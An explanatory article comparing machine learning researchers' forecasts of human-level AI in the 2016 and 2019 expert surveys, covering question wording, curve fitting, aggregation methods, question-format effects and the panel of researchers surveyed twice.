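# Machine learning researchers' forecasts of human-level AI in the 2016 and 2019 surveys

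## The two surveys and how their questions matched

Two overlapping teams of researchers, one in 2016 and the other in 2019, asked people who publish at the leading machine learning conferences when machines would be able to do all or nearly all human work. Both teams called this HLMI. The abbreviation stood for "high-level machine intelligence" in 2016, but most respondents in 2019 were asked about "human-level machine intelligence", which was defined differently.

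Comparing the two surveys helps show whether researchers' expectations changed between 2016 and 2019. Notable advances in those years included BERT, an influential language model that Google published in 2018, and Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University that beat top poker players in July 2019. If this kind of progress surprised researchers, they should have moved their dates for HLMI earlier, but if it was roughly what they expected, the dates should have stayed the same. The ideal comparison would ask similar people the same question both times. The two surveys come close to that for a small group of researchers and less close for a large one.

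Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the consequences of human-level AI, ran the 2016 survey in collaboration with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. The five published their main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, ran the 2019 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported its forecasts. Zhang and Dafoe co-wrote both papers. The second team also had the individual answers from 2016, so it could compare a person's later forecast with their earlier one.

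### The samples

Both teams recruited from the same two conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, renamed NeurIPS in 2018). In 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings, and 352 replied between 3 May and 28 June, a response rate of 21%. The team offered payment, kept the survey to about 12 minutes and left its subject out of the invitation, so that researchers with strong views on advanced AI would be no more likely than others to take part.

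For 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings and received 524 replies (20%). They removed 214 people who had skipped the forecasting questions, 12 whose answers did not rise over time as they must (an event cannot be less likely by 2050 than by 2040), and 2 who had entered unintelligible text instead of a number. That left 296 people, 289 of whom gave the HLMI forecasts. These researchers are called the "new sample" below.

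The 20% response rate may be slightly too high. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), which used another part of the same survey to study where AI researchers would like to live, gives a rate of 17%, based on the same 524 replies from 3,030 people contacted. The 3,030 include the researchers from 2016 whom the team contacted again. If the 524 replies include them too, the response rate among the 2018 authors alone was probably nearer 17% than 20%, but this doesn't affect the forecasts.

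Some of the 2019 survey's forecasts date from 2020. Most of the answers arrived between 16 September and 13 October 2019, but a technical error had left some questions out of the questionnaire for part of the sample. The team sent out a corrected version, which people completed between 10 and 14 March 2020.

Zhang and colleagues also went back to all 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 (24%) replied. After exclusions, the team could match the HLMI forecasts of 49 people, called the "panel", with their forecasts from three years before. As far as the team knew, nobody had asked the same people twice to forecast AI progress before.

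In both surveys, respondents were somewhat less established than non-respondents. The 2016 respondents had about 2,700 citations on average, against about 4,500 for a random sample of non-respondents. In 2019, a third of respondents were still doing a PhD, compared with a fifth of non-respondents. Because both samples skewed in the same direction, the skew distorts a comparison between the surveys less than it would if only one were skewed. Also, in 2016 neither citations nor seniority predicted when a researcher expected HLMI.

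The panel's low share of researchers who studied in Asia could matter more. Only 14% of those who responded again in 2019 had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not respond again. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI much sooner than those who had studied in North America. This imbalance cannot by itself create a change between 2016 and 2019, because each panel member's answers are compared with their own earlier ones, but it makes the panel a weaker guide to what the whole 2016 group would have said.

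### Two question formats and one curve

Both surveys asked each respondent for three numbers, in one of two formats, rather than a single date. In 2016, half the respondents received each format, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

In the fixed-years format, researchers are given a set of dates and estimate the probability that HLMI will exist by each one. A researcher might answer 5% for 10 years, 20% for 20 years and 45% for 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, researchers are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. A researcher might answer 15, 40 and 100 years. In both surveys, people who had the fixed-years format gave answers that implied later dates, though logically the format should make no difference. Each answer in either format marks a point on the same curve, the cumulative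 distribution function, which gives the probability that HLMI will have arrived by each future year.

Half of the respondents gave probabilities for set years, and the other half gave years for set probabilities. Their raw answers have no common scale, so combining the two formats requires fitting a curve to each respondent's three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out a further problem, that "in 20 years" means a different calendar year in each repeat of the survey.

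Both teams dealt with this by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. The gamma is a family of curves that start at zero probability in the year of the survey and climb towards 100%. Two numbers fix any one of them: a shape, which governs how the climb bends, and a scale, which stretches the curve over more years or fewer. Write F(t) for the height of the curve t years after the survey, and suppose that a respondent has given probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃. The fitting procedure, least squares, searches for the shape and scale that make

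(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible. From the fitted curve one can then read off a probability for any year, or a year for any probability, whichever format the person had.

The fit is usually imperfect, because a gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and in general can't pass exactly through three points. For the researcher who answered 15, 40 and 100 years, which were also the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question in 2016, a gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 85 years. The least-squares curve is therefore a compromise among the three answers. Adamczewski, who worked with the data from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, found that some individual fits were poor. In the worst of them, the curve matched two of the answers but was far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% one. Replacing the gamma with curves that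 pass through all three points made very little difference to the combined forecast. These findings are reassuring here because comparisons between 2016 and 2019 rest mostly on the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

Fitting a gamma distribution also means assuming that HLMI will eventually happen, since every gamma curve ends up at 100%, so it cannot represent the view of someone who thinks HLMI may never happen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise caution about the far end of the curves. The two papers used different methods to merge several hundred individual curves into a single forecast.

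### What each group read

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, an export of the questionnaire, contains the 2016 wording, and Zhang and colleagues print the two 2019 versions in an appendix. The panel received the 2016 question again, but the new sample received a different one.

| | 2016 survey | 2019 new sample | 2019 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the event | High-level machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence | High-level machine intelligence |
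| Definition | Unaided machines can accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers" | Machines can collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019 | Same as 2016 |
| Cost condition | Machines must be cheaper | None | Machines must be cheaper |
| Tasks set aside | Aspects of tasks where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member | Tasks that law or culture restricts to humans, such as jury service | Same as 2016 |
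| "Think feasibility, not adoption" | Included | Not included | Included |
| Assumption that science continues without major disruption | Included | Not included | Included |
| Horizons in the fixed-years format | 10, 20 and 40 years | 10, 20 and 50 years | 10, 20 and 40 years |
| Levels in the fixed-probabilities format | 10%, 50% and 90% | 10%, 50% and 90% | 10%, 50% and 90% |

For the new sample, "economically relevant" tasks were those listed in O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves.

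The 40-year horizon in the 2016 HLMI question was a typing error, according to AI Impacts. The team had meant to use 10, 20 and 50 years, as it did for its questions about particular occupations. (Grace and colleagues' paper gives the horizons as 10, 25 and 50 years, which does not match the questionnaire.) In 2019 Zhang and colleagues kept the 40 for the panel, so that its members would answer the same question as before, and used 50 for the new sample. The difference affects only people who had the fixed-years format. A consistent forecaster's curve would be the same whether sampled at 40 or 50 years, but a gamma curve rarely passes through all three points, so moving one of them can shift the fit a little.

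The change of definition matters much more, and it mostly makes HLMI easier to achieve. Under the 2016 wording, a single task that machines could not do would mean HLMI had not arrived. Under the 2019 wording, almost a tenth of all paid tasks could remain beyond them, and these might well be the hardest. A machine that operated better than the typical surgeon at ten times the price would count only under the 2019 wording. Any world that meets the 2016 definition also meets the 2019 one, or very nearly, so a consistent forecaster should give the 2019 event at least as high a probability by any given year. Grace and colleagues had applied the same reasoning to earlier surveys, arguing that less demanding definitions should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

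The 2016 survey told respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major negative disruption, but the 2019 survey did not. This could affect the forecasts. For example, a researcher might see a 10% chance that a catastrophe stops AI research before HLMI arrives, and otherwise give HLMI an even chance of existing by 2060. That researcher should answer 50% for 2060 with the 2016 instruction and 45% without it, so the year in which they forecast a 50% chance would be later without the instruction. The 2019 survey also lacked the reminder to think about feasibility, which could have made forecasts later if some respondents pictured machines actually in use, although the phrase "able to perform" in its definition points to capability.

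Neither omission looks large enough to cancel the easier definition, unless researchers thought a severe disruption fairly likely. If beliefs had not changed, the 2019 respondents should therefore have given somewhat earlier dates than the 2016 respondents. It is hard to say how much earlier, because people answering a short online survey may not weigh the difference between "every task" and "more than 90%". In 2016, respondents asked when machines could take over all occupations gave far later dates than those asked when machines could do all tasks, though the two events are nearly identical. The 50% year barely moved, from 2058 to 2060, when Zhang and colleagues analysed both surveys by one method. This could mean that beliefs were steady and respondents read the question inattentively, or it could hide a real shift towards later dates.

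### The dispute over comparability

In 2022, AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey with almost all of the questions unchanged. On the results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it wrote that the 2019 team had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so that "much of their data is not directly comparable". It added that the risk of rewording was greater because the 2016 answers had proved so sensitive to framing.

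Zach Stein-Perlman (2022) announced the new findings on an online forum on behalf of AI Impacts, in *2022 AI expert survey results*. Within hours, Markus Anderljung, one of Zhang's co-authors, pointed out in a comment that the people who took part in both 2016 and 2019 had received exactly the same question each time. He said this was true for both HLMI and the milestones, which were specific tasks, such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics contest, that respondents gave separate forecasts for. Stein-Perlman agreed that the panel's data were "certainly comparable" and maintained only that some of the other responses might not be.

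The questionnaires confirm Anderljung's account of the HLMI question, including the typing error. His claim about the milestones was too strong, since Zhang and colleagues report that they changed the fixed-years horizons for those questions from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10, even for the panel. The point on which the two men agreed applies to 49 people, 27 of whom had the fixed-probabilities format and 22 the fixed-years format. AI Impacts' objection still holds for the 289 forecasters in the new sample, and any comparison of their dates with those from 2016 has to allow for a different, and probably easier, definition.

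## Comparing separate samples from 2016 and 2019

The new definition makes it harder to compare the 2016 respondents with the new sample. Another difficulty is that three different dates are cited for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing, and two of them come from the same set of answers.

| 50% year | Whose answers | How the curves were merged |
|---|---|---|
| 2061 | 2016 respondents | Mean-probabilities method, as Grace and colleagues published it |
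| 2058 | 2016 respondents | Median-parameters method, in Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis |
| 2060 | 2019 new sample | Median-parameters method |

Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years of 2016, or by 2061. Zhang and colleagues later reanalysed those answers with the method they had chosen for their own survey and got 2058. The same method gave 2060 for the new sample, so the forecast moves two years later when both samples are analysed the same way. Comparing 2060 with the originally reported 2061 makes the forecast seem to move a year earlier, but those two figures come from different methods as well as different respondents.

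Zhang and colleagues make the matched comparison, with a footnote about the reanalysis. Other writers make the mixed comparison when they collect headline figures. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute about its 2022 forecasting tournament, lists 2060 for the 2019 survey and 2061 for the 2016 survey on adjacent lines, with no note that the methods differ. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a running table last updated in 2024, lists 2061 for the 2016 survey and 2059 for the 2019 survey.

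AI Impacts gives 2039, 2059 and 2119 as the 10%, 50% and 90% years, but the new sample's combined curve gives 2034, 2060 and 2107, so the 2059 date does not come from that curve. The dates in the table are exactly 20, 40 and 100 years after 2019, and these intervals were the median answers of the 27 panel members who had the fixed-probabilities format. The row probably records raw answers in that one format, while the 2016 figure comes from a curve built from both formats.

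Even in the original paper, Grace and colleagues used a second date, 2057, when they compared their respondents with those of a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. A footnote there refers to medians, so 2057 may be the median of the individual dates.

The change is so small that its direction may depend on the method. Zhang and colleagues describe the 50% years that the two methods gave for the 2019 data as "remarkably close". If so, using the older method for both surveys would move the forecast from 2061 to around 2060, and might show a slight shift earlier.

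### The date and the wait

By the matched method, the 50% year moved from 2058 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2019 survey. Because the surveys were three years apart, the forecast wait fell from 42 years to 41.

The calendar date is a better guide than the number of years away to whether researchers changed their minds. A researcher who learned nothing surprising between the surveys should have kept nearly the same date. The 2016 curve gave HLMI only a 2% chance of arriving by 2025, so its absence in the first three years should move the 50% year later by a few months at most. That researcher would have put HLMI about 39 years away in 2019, and the new sample put it 41 years away. If researchers always placed HLMI the same number of years away, the date would have moved three years later. The actual change lies between these two patterns and is too small to tell them apart.

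When surveys are further apart, the forecast number of years remaining and the forecast date can change by quite different amounts. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, although the date had moved only from 2061 to 2059.

### Two ways to merge individual curves

Both teams first fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's forecasts. Grace and colleagues used the mean-probabilities method, which averages the curves' probabilities for each future year. The median-parameters method takes the median of the respondents' shape values and the median of their scale values, then draws a single gamma curve from those two numbers.

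Suppose three respondents have exponential curves (gamma curves with a shape of 1) with scales of 20, 60 and 200 years. For a respondent with scale s, the probability that HLMI has arrived after t years is 1 − e^(−t/s).

The median scale is 60, so the median-parameters curve is the same as the middle respondent's. It reaches 50% after about 42 years (60 × ln 2) and 90% after about 138 years (60 × ln 10). The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 38 years but 90% only after about 251 years.

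| Years after the survey | Scale 20 | Scale 60 | Scale 200 | Mean-probabilities | Median-parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 15% | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| 42 | 88% | 50% | 19% | 52% | 50% |
| 138 | 99.9% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 251 | 100% | 98% | 71% | 90% | 98% |

Most of the difference at the far end comes from the sceptic with the 200-year scale. This person gives HLMI only a 50% chance of existing after 138 years, which holds the average down to 80%. The median-parameters method would produce the same combined curve even if the sceptic's scale were 2,000 years. At the near end, the optimist with the 20-year scale raises the average, so it reaches 10% after 4.6 years instead of 6.3.

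The same happens with the real answers from 2016. Averaging them gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years, or by 2025, but the median-parameters method puts the 10% year at 2032. Changing the method moved the 50% year three years earlier and the 10% year seven years later. Both shifts are larger than the two-year gap between the matched 2016 and 2019 curves at those points. The published 10% year moves from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey, while the matched figures are 2032 and 2034.

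The example is simpler than the real data because all three respondents have the same shape. When shapes differ too, taking the median shape and median scale separately can produce a curve that matches no respondent's. Three respondents with shapes of 1, 2 and 4 and scales of 60, 20 and 40 years would reach 50% after about 42, 34 and 147 years. A curve with the median shape of 2 and the median scale of 40 years reaches 50% after about 67 years, while the middle respondent reaches it after about 42. So 2060 is not necessarily the date that the middle researcher in the new sample would give.

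### Why the method changed

Zhang and colleagues had committed to the mean-probabilities method in a pre-analysis plan, which researchers write so that they cannot choose a method based on its results. They disclosed that they had departed from the plan and also ran the original method as a check.

One reason they gave for switching was that the median-parameters method is simpler to compute and less sensitive to outliers. They also wanted to avoid a known fault of averages, which Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. If several people think an event is 95% likely, a careless answer can be at most 5 points too high but may be far too low, so errors pull the average towards 50%. The median does not have this problem. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022) likewise note that averaging probabilities gives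 an underconfident forecast even when each forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. But Baron and colleagues also describe another source of underconfidence, which taking the median does not remove. Each forecaster hedges because of what they personally do not know, even if others in the group know it.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues cite two works as evidence that their new method forecasts more accurately. One is Tidwell's dissertation, *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief* (2017), but a different method, a Bayesian mixture model, did best there. Tidwell also found that exponential curves predicted better than gamma curves, which tended to follow the individual answers too closely. When an event happened long after the last date that forecasters had considered, the combined curve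 depended heavily on the model's assumptions. This is a reason to be wary of the 90% year, because members of the new sample who had the fixed-years format gave no probability for any date after 2069, and the combined curve reaches 90% in 2107.

The gamma curve assumes that HLMI eventually arrives, which adds to the uncertainty at that end. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this assumption partly explains why their combined curve is steeper than the alternatives they tried. It could explain why the curve is steeper than a smoothed line through the raw answers, which assumes no particular shape, but not why it is steeper than the mean-probabilities curve, which is also an average of gamma curves.

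These arguments are mainly about how to predict HLMI well. Treating both surveys the same way matters more for detecting a change of opinion.

### The matched curves

Zhang and colleagues give the years in which each median-parameters curve reaches various probabilities. The waits in this table count from 2016 and 2019.

| Probability of HLMI | 2016 respondents | 2019 new sample | Wait in 2016 | Wait in 2019 |
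|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2034 | 16 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 2039 | 2041 | 23 years | 22 years |
| 50% | 2058 | 2060 | 42 years | 41 years |
| 80% | 2086 | 2088 | 70 years | 69 years |
| 90% | 2106 | 2107 | 90 years | 88 years |

The whole curve moved between one and three years later. The chance of HLMI fell from 53% to 50% by 2060, from 22% to 18% by 2040, and from 7% to 5% by 2030, which is the largest proportional drop of the three. Some of this may come from the fitting, because a gamma curve starts at zero in the year of the survey, so the 2019 curve had three fewer years to rise before any given date.

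### Whether the difference could be chance

A gap of this size might only reflect which researchers happened to reply. Zhang and colleagues checked this with randomisation tests. If the survey year made no difference, the labels "2016" and "2019" on the responses would be interchangeable. Each test shuffles the labels, builds two new combined curves, measures the gap between them, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

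The team measured the gap between the curves in two ways over the years 2019 to 2080. The Wasserstein metric is the area between the curves. For the new sample, it corresponds to an average gap of about 3 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.597, so about six shuffles in ten produced a gap at least that large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical distance between the curves. It was 4.3 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.648.

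Zhang and colleagues also ran the tests on all the 2019 respondents, including the panel, whose forecasts were later. The largest distance rose to 6.8 points, and the p-values fell to 0.289 for the area and 0.329 for the distance. This comparison is harder to interpret because it mixes two definitions of HLMI and includes the panel members in both samples.

The tests cannot establish that experts' thinking about HLMI was stable, although Zhang and colleagues take the results as a sign that it was. A p-value of 0.597 means that the answers are compatible with both no change and a moderate change. When the team included the panel, the area between the curves was about 65% larger, roughly what a four-year shift would produce, and it was still far from significant.

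The changed definition is a bigger problem. Suppose the easier wording alone made forecasts five years earlier, but researchers had also come to expect HLMI seven years later. The 50% year would then have moved from 2058 to 2060, as it did, and the test would have found no difference. A larger sample would not help, because the test compares answers and cannot separate a change in belief from a change in the question.

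A change in the mix of respondents may also have hidden a small shift towards later dates. Among those whose education is known, about a third of the 2016 respondents and 39% of the 2019 respondents had taken their first degree in Asia. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found a combined forecast of 30 years for researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had in North America. Other things being equal, the larger share of respondents from Asian universities should therefore have made the 2019 date slightly earlier.

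### How much the analysis affects a headline date

A two-year change is small compared with how much different choices of analysis can shift the forecast. Adamczewski varied these choices one at a time using data from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which used the same definition of HLMI as the 2016 survey.

Changing how the gamma curves were fitted had as little effect on the combined forecast as replacing them. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted gamma curve gave it 99.98%. That is the difference between odds of 9 to 1 and thousands to 1, but under least squares it counts as an error of only ten percentage points. Adamczewski tried a measure of error that penalises such misses more heavily, which improved the worst fits but hardly changed the combined curve.

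Merging the curves differently had a larger effect. Adamczewski took the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year instead of their mean. This differs from the median-parameters method, though the two give the same result in the example of the three exponential curves. On every question he plotted, the median curve began below the mean curve and later rose above it. But he rated his confidence that the median was an improvement as "very low".

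A mean barely reflects extreme doubt. The mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and if the more doubtful forecaster drops to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the result would fall from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use this method for his main result because many of the fitted curves had values indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

Adamczewski's 50% year depended most on whether he included the question about machines taking over all occupations. By the mean-probabilities method, the 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2110 for occupations. He pooled the two sets of answers with equal weight and, with his other changes, got 2073.

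He was most confident about showing how much researchers disagree, a change that does not affect any dates. The published graph of the 2016 forecast has a narrow band around the combined curve. The band shows how much the curve might have varied with a different sample of researchers, but it is easy to mistake for the range of their opinions. In the 2023 data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the entire graph.

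Adamczewski suggests quoting the 20% and 80% years of a forecast like this instead of reducing it to its 50% year. The median-parameters method gives 2039 and 2086 for the 2016 respondents and 2041 and 2088 for the new sample, a span of 47 years in each survey.

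## Question format and the researchers who were asked twice

The format of the question changed researchers' answers far more than the three years between the surveys did. Both surveys measured this effect by giving different groups different versions of the same question. In the panel, the 49 people who answered in both years, most of the change in forecasts came from members who had one of the two formats.

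### Years or probabilities

People answer in years in the fixed-probabilities format and in probabilities in the fixed-years format. In 2016, the median respondent who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away. Half of that group therefore thought HLMI was at least 50% likely within 40 years, so the group's median probability for that horizon was 50%. The people who gave probabilities answered the 40-year question directly, and their median was 30%. The team assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs, and most of the 20-point gap must come from the format.

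*Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reported the same pattern in earlier tests on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The pattern also appeared when the 2016 respondents forecast the automation of particular occupations. The table below uses medians that AI Impacts published, at horizons where both formats give a figure.

| Event | Years ahead | Median probability, people who gave years | Median probability, people who gave probabilities |
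|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver automatable | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver automatable | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson automatable | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon automatable | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon automatable | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher automatable | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| All occupations automatable | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |

The formats give matching forecasts for truck drivers at ten years, but the gap between them is wider at the later horizon for both truck drivers and surgeons. AI Impacts' page on the effect, *Chance date bias*, therefore describes the curves from people who gave probabilities as "a little flatter".

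The 2016 team compared a date of 2057 with Toby Walsh's survey. According to Grace's post, that date was the median 50% year from the people who gave years, so the comparison used only the question format that produced earlier dates.

For the 2019 new sample, Zhang and colleagues estimated the format's effect with a regression that also included education, citations and other characteristics. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of years until each person's 50% year, and the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.570. This corresponds to multiplying the number of years by e^(−0.570), or about 0.57, so people who gave years put HLMI 43% nearer than similar people who gave probabilities. The paper gives the difference as "57% shorter", apparently because someone read the coefficient as a percentage. It also reports that forecasts from researchers who had studied in Asia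 were 49% shorter than those from researchers who had studied in North America. The same mistake seems to affect that figure, since the coefficients imply 38% or 39%.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.195 that is consistent with anything from about 17% to 61% shorter. Zhang and colleagues warn that none of the significant results in these regressions would survive a Holm correction for multiple comparisons, and ask anyone citing the results to say so. The correction uses a stricter threshold because a model with many predictors is more likely to produce a low p-value by chance. With the 16 predictors in this model, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/16, or about 0.003, and the one for format is roughly 0.004. The warning matters less for format than for the other predictors, because the 2016 results had already given a reason to expect this effect in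 this direction.

Later surveys also found a difference between the question formats. In the 2022 survey, Grace reported a combined forecast of 29 years from the people who gave years and 46 from those who gave probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported 17 and 34 years for the 2023 survey. The shorter forecast was 57% of the longer one in 2019, 63% in 2022 and 50% in 2023.

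### Tasks or occupations

A second experiment in the 2016 survey, which asked some respondents about "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI, produced a much larger gap. Full automation was defined as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues found that the aggregate forecast was a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years, compared with 45 years for HLMI, and a 10% chance within 20 years, compared with nine.

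If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents expected it 77 years later. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. Respondents also expected HLMI before the automation of AI research, although AI research consists of tasks too.

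The respondents who forecast full automation also gave inconsistent answers. They first gave dates for four occupations, then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Among those who answered in years, the median date for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years away for this late occupation but 90 years away for all occupations together. Full automation includes the late occupation and cannot come before it, so some respondents probably contradicted themselves between the two questions.

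AI Impacts repeated the experiment in 2022 and 2023, and both times respondents forecast full automation more than 60 years later than HLMI. The 50% year for full automation also shifted between surveys, from 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

The 2024 paper says the cause of the gap is unknown but offers several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Thinking through particular jobs may make people more cautious about all of them. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction not to.

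A former AI Impacts employee weighed these explanations in an online essay, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. The disruption clause seems an unlikely explanation, because respondents would have had to read the wording very closely and also expect a catastrophe within decades. Confusion with adoption would imply that respondents expected employers to go on hiring people for more than 50 years after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. The former employee's best guess is that "task" makes people think of something narrow and well specified, whereas a job includes vaguer responsibilities.

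The essay also suggests that people treated the examples they had just seen as typical. Before the main question, respondents saw either four occupations or four specific tasks, and they expected the tasks sooner. This can only partly explain the 2016 result. Grace and colleagues list that survey's questions in roughly the order people answered them, and the HLMI question comes well before the specific tasks. The occupations could still have made the full automation dates later, but the tasks could hardly have made the HLMI dates earlier. Existing data from the later surveys could be used to test whether respondents who happened to see harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

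The gap makes the 2019 survey's new definition harder to interpret. Its lower bar should have made forecasts earlier, but it also mentioned occupations and paid workers, which could have made them later if thinking about jobs makes researchers more cautious. The two effects might roughly cancel, and no survey has compared the two definitions using randomly chosen groups.

Most readers see only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

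### Which format is more accurate

Nobody has shown whether people forecast HLMI more accurately when asked for years or for probabilities. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that earlier forecasting research had found differences between the formats but gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate, so they weighted both equally. AI Impacts, however, writes on its page about the effect that it has not seen the bias elsewhere. The 2024 paper still did not answer the question, and Zhang and colleagues list it as one for future research. The HLMI forecasts cannot yet settle the question because HLMI has not arrived.

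The cause is also unknown. The essay on full automation takes the effect as a sign that many researchers have no clear and consistent forecast. If so, they may build one on the spot from the numbers in the question. The formats also differ in how easily people can express doubt in them. Someone who thinks HLMI may never happen can give low probabilities for every date, but the other format asks for the year in which the chance reaches 90%. Some respondents in 2023 wrote "never" or "infinity" there, which the team recorded as 100 million years. Others may have named a date they did not believe in. That would make the answers in years too early, at least for sceptics, but this is only a guess.

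Grace and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that if small changes in wording can move the answers this much, even the combined answer to any one question is a poor guide to when the event will happen. This is a serious problem for predicting when HLMI will arrive, but less so for comparing forecasts over time, since a bias that affects both surveys equally cancels out. The panel suits such a comparison well because each member had the same question format in both years.

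### What the panel said in 2016 and 2019

The panel's combined forecast, calculated by the median-parameters method, moved later at every level of probability.

| Probability of HLMI | Panel in 2016 | Panel in 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2037 | 2042 | 5 years later |
| 20% | 2044 | 2051 | 7 years later |
| 50% | 2062 | 2076 | 14 years later |
| 80% | 2088 | 2111 | 23 years later |
| 90% | 2105 | 2134 | 29 years later |

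Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the forecast chance of HLMI by 2060 fell from 47% to about 31%, and the chance by 2040 fell from 15% to 8%. The forecast time until a 50% chance of HLMI grew from 46 years to 57, even though three years had passed.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same randomisation tests on the panel as on the new sample. Between 2019 and 2080, the panel's two curves were about 11 percentage points apart on average, more than three times the gap for the new sample. The difference was not significant by the Wasserstein metric (p = 0.101) or by the largest distance between the curves, which was 19 points (p = 0.111). A further test, on changes within individuals, was not significant either.

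The paper's abstract says the change was not significant "likely due to the small size of our panel sample". A sample of 49 can easily miss a real change, but it can also show a sizeable one by chance when forecasts haven't changed.

The raw answers look quite different in the two formats.

| Question | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 | Mean in 2016 | Mean in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% (27 people) | 17 | 20 | 75 | 42 |
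| Years until 50% (27 people) | 47 | 40 | 453 | 125 |
| Years until 90% (27 people) | 97 | 100 | 11,315 | 625 |
| Probability within 10 years (22 people) | 2% | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Probability within 20 years (22 people) | 10% | 4% | 21% | 11% |
| Probability within 40 years (22 people) | 22% | 10% | 42% | 25% |

The 27 people who gave years hardly changed their forecasts, judging by the medians. Their median 50% date moved from about 2063 to 2060, while their median 10% and 90% dates each moved six or seven years later. Zhang and colleagues compared all of the group's answers using a clustered Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size, checks whether increases and decreases balance, and allows for each person having given three answers. It gave a p-value of 0.86. If the test used the raw answers, it compared the number of years remaining when each survey was taken. Because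 the surveys were three years apart, the result is then compatible with dates that moved about three years later.

The 22 people who gave probabilities roughly halved them in the second survey. The same test gave a p-value of 0.026. The raw figures understate the change because the 40-year horizon moved from 2056 to 2059, so someone whose views had not changed should have given a slightly higher probability the second time. Based on the slope between the group's 2016 medians for 20 and 40 years, the median should have risen from 22% to about 24%, but it fell to 10%.

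A fall of this kind has a large effect on the 50% year because these people gave no probability for any date more than 40 years ahead, so the fitted curve has to extend their answers to 50%. A gamma curve with a shape parameter of 1.5 comes within two percentage points of all three of the group's medians in each survey. Such a curve reaches 50% after about 87 years with the 2016 medians and about 162 years with the 2019 medians. The panel's combined date moved by much less because it uses the median parameters of all 49 people, but the 14-year shift is still due in large part to extrapolation from low probabilities.

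### Why the panel's forecast moved

A general change of mind should have appeared in both question formats, but the people who gave years moved their median 50% date a little earlier. There is no obvious reason why only researchers who answered in probabilities would have become more pessimistic about AI progress. Some panel members may still have come to think HLMI was further away, and the new sample's date also moved slightly later, even though its definition was probably easier to meet.

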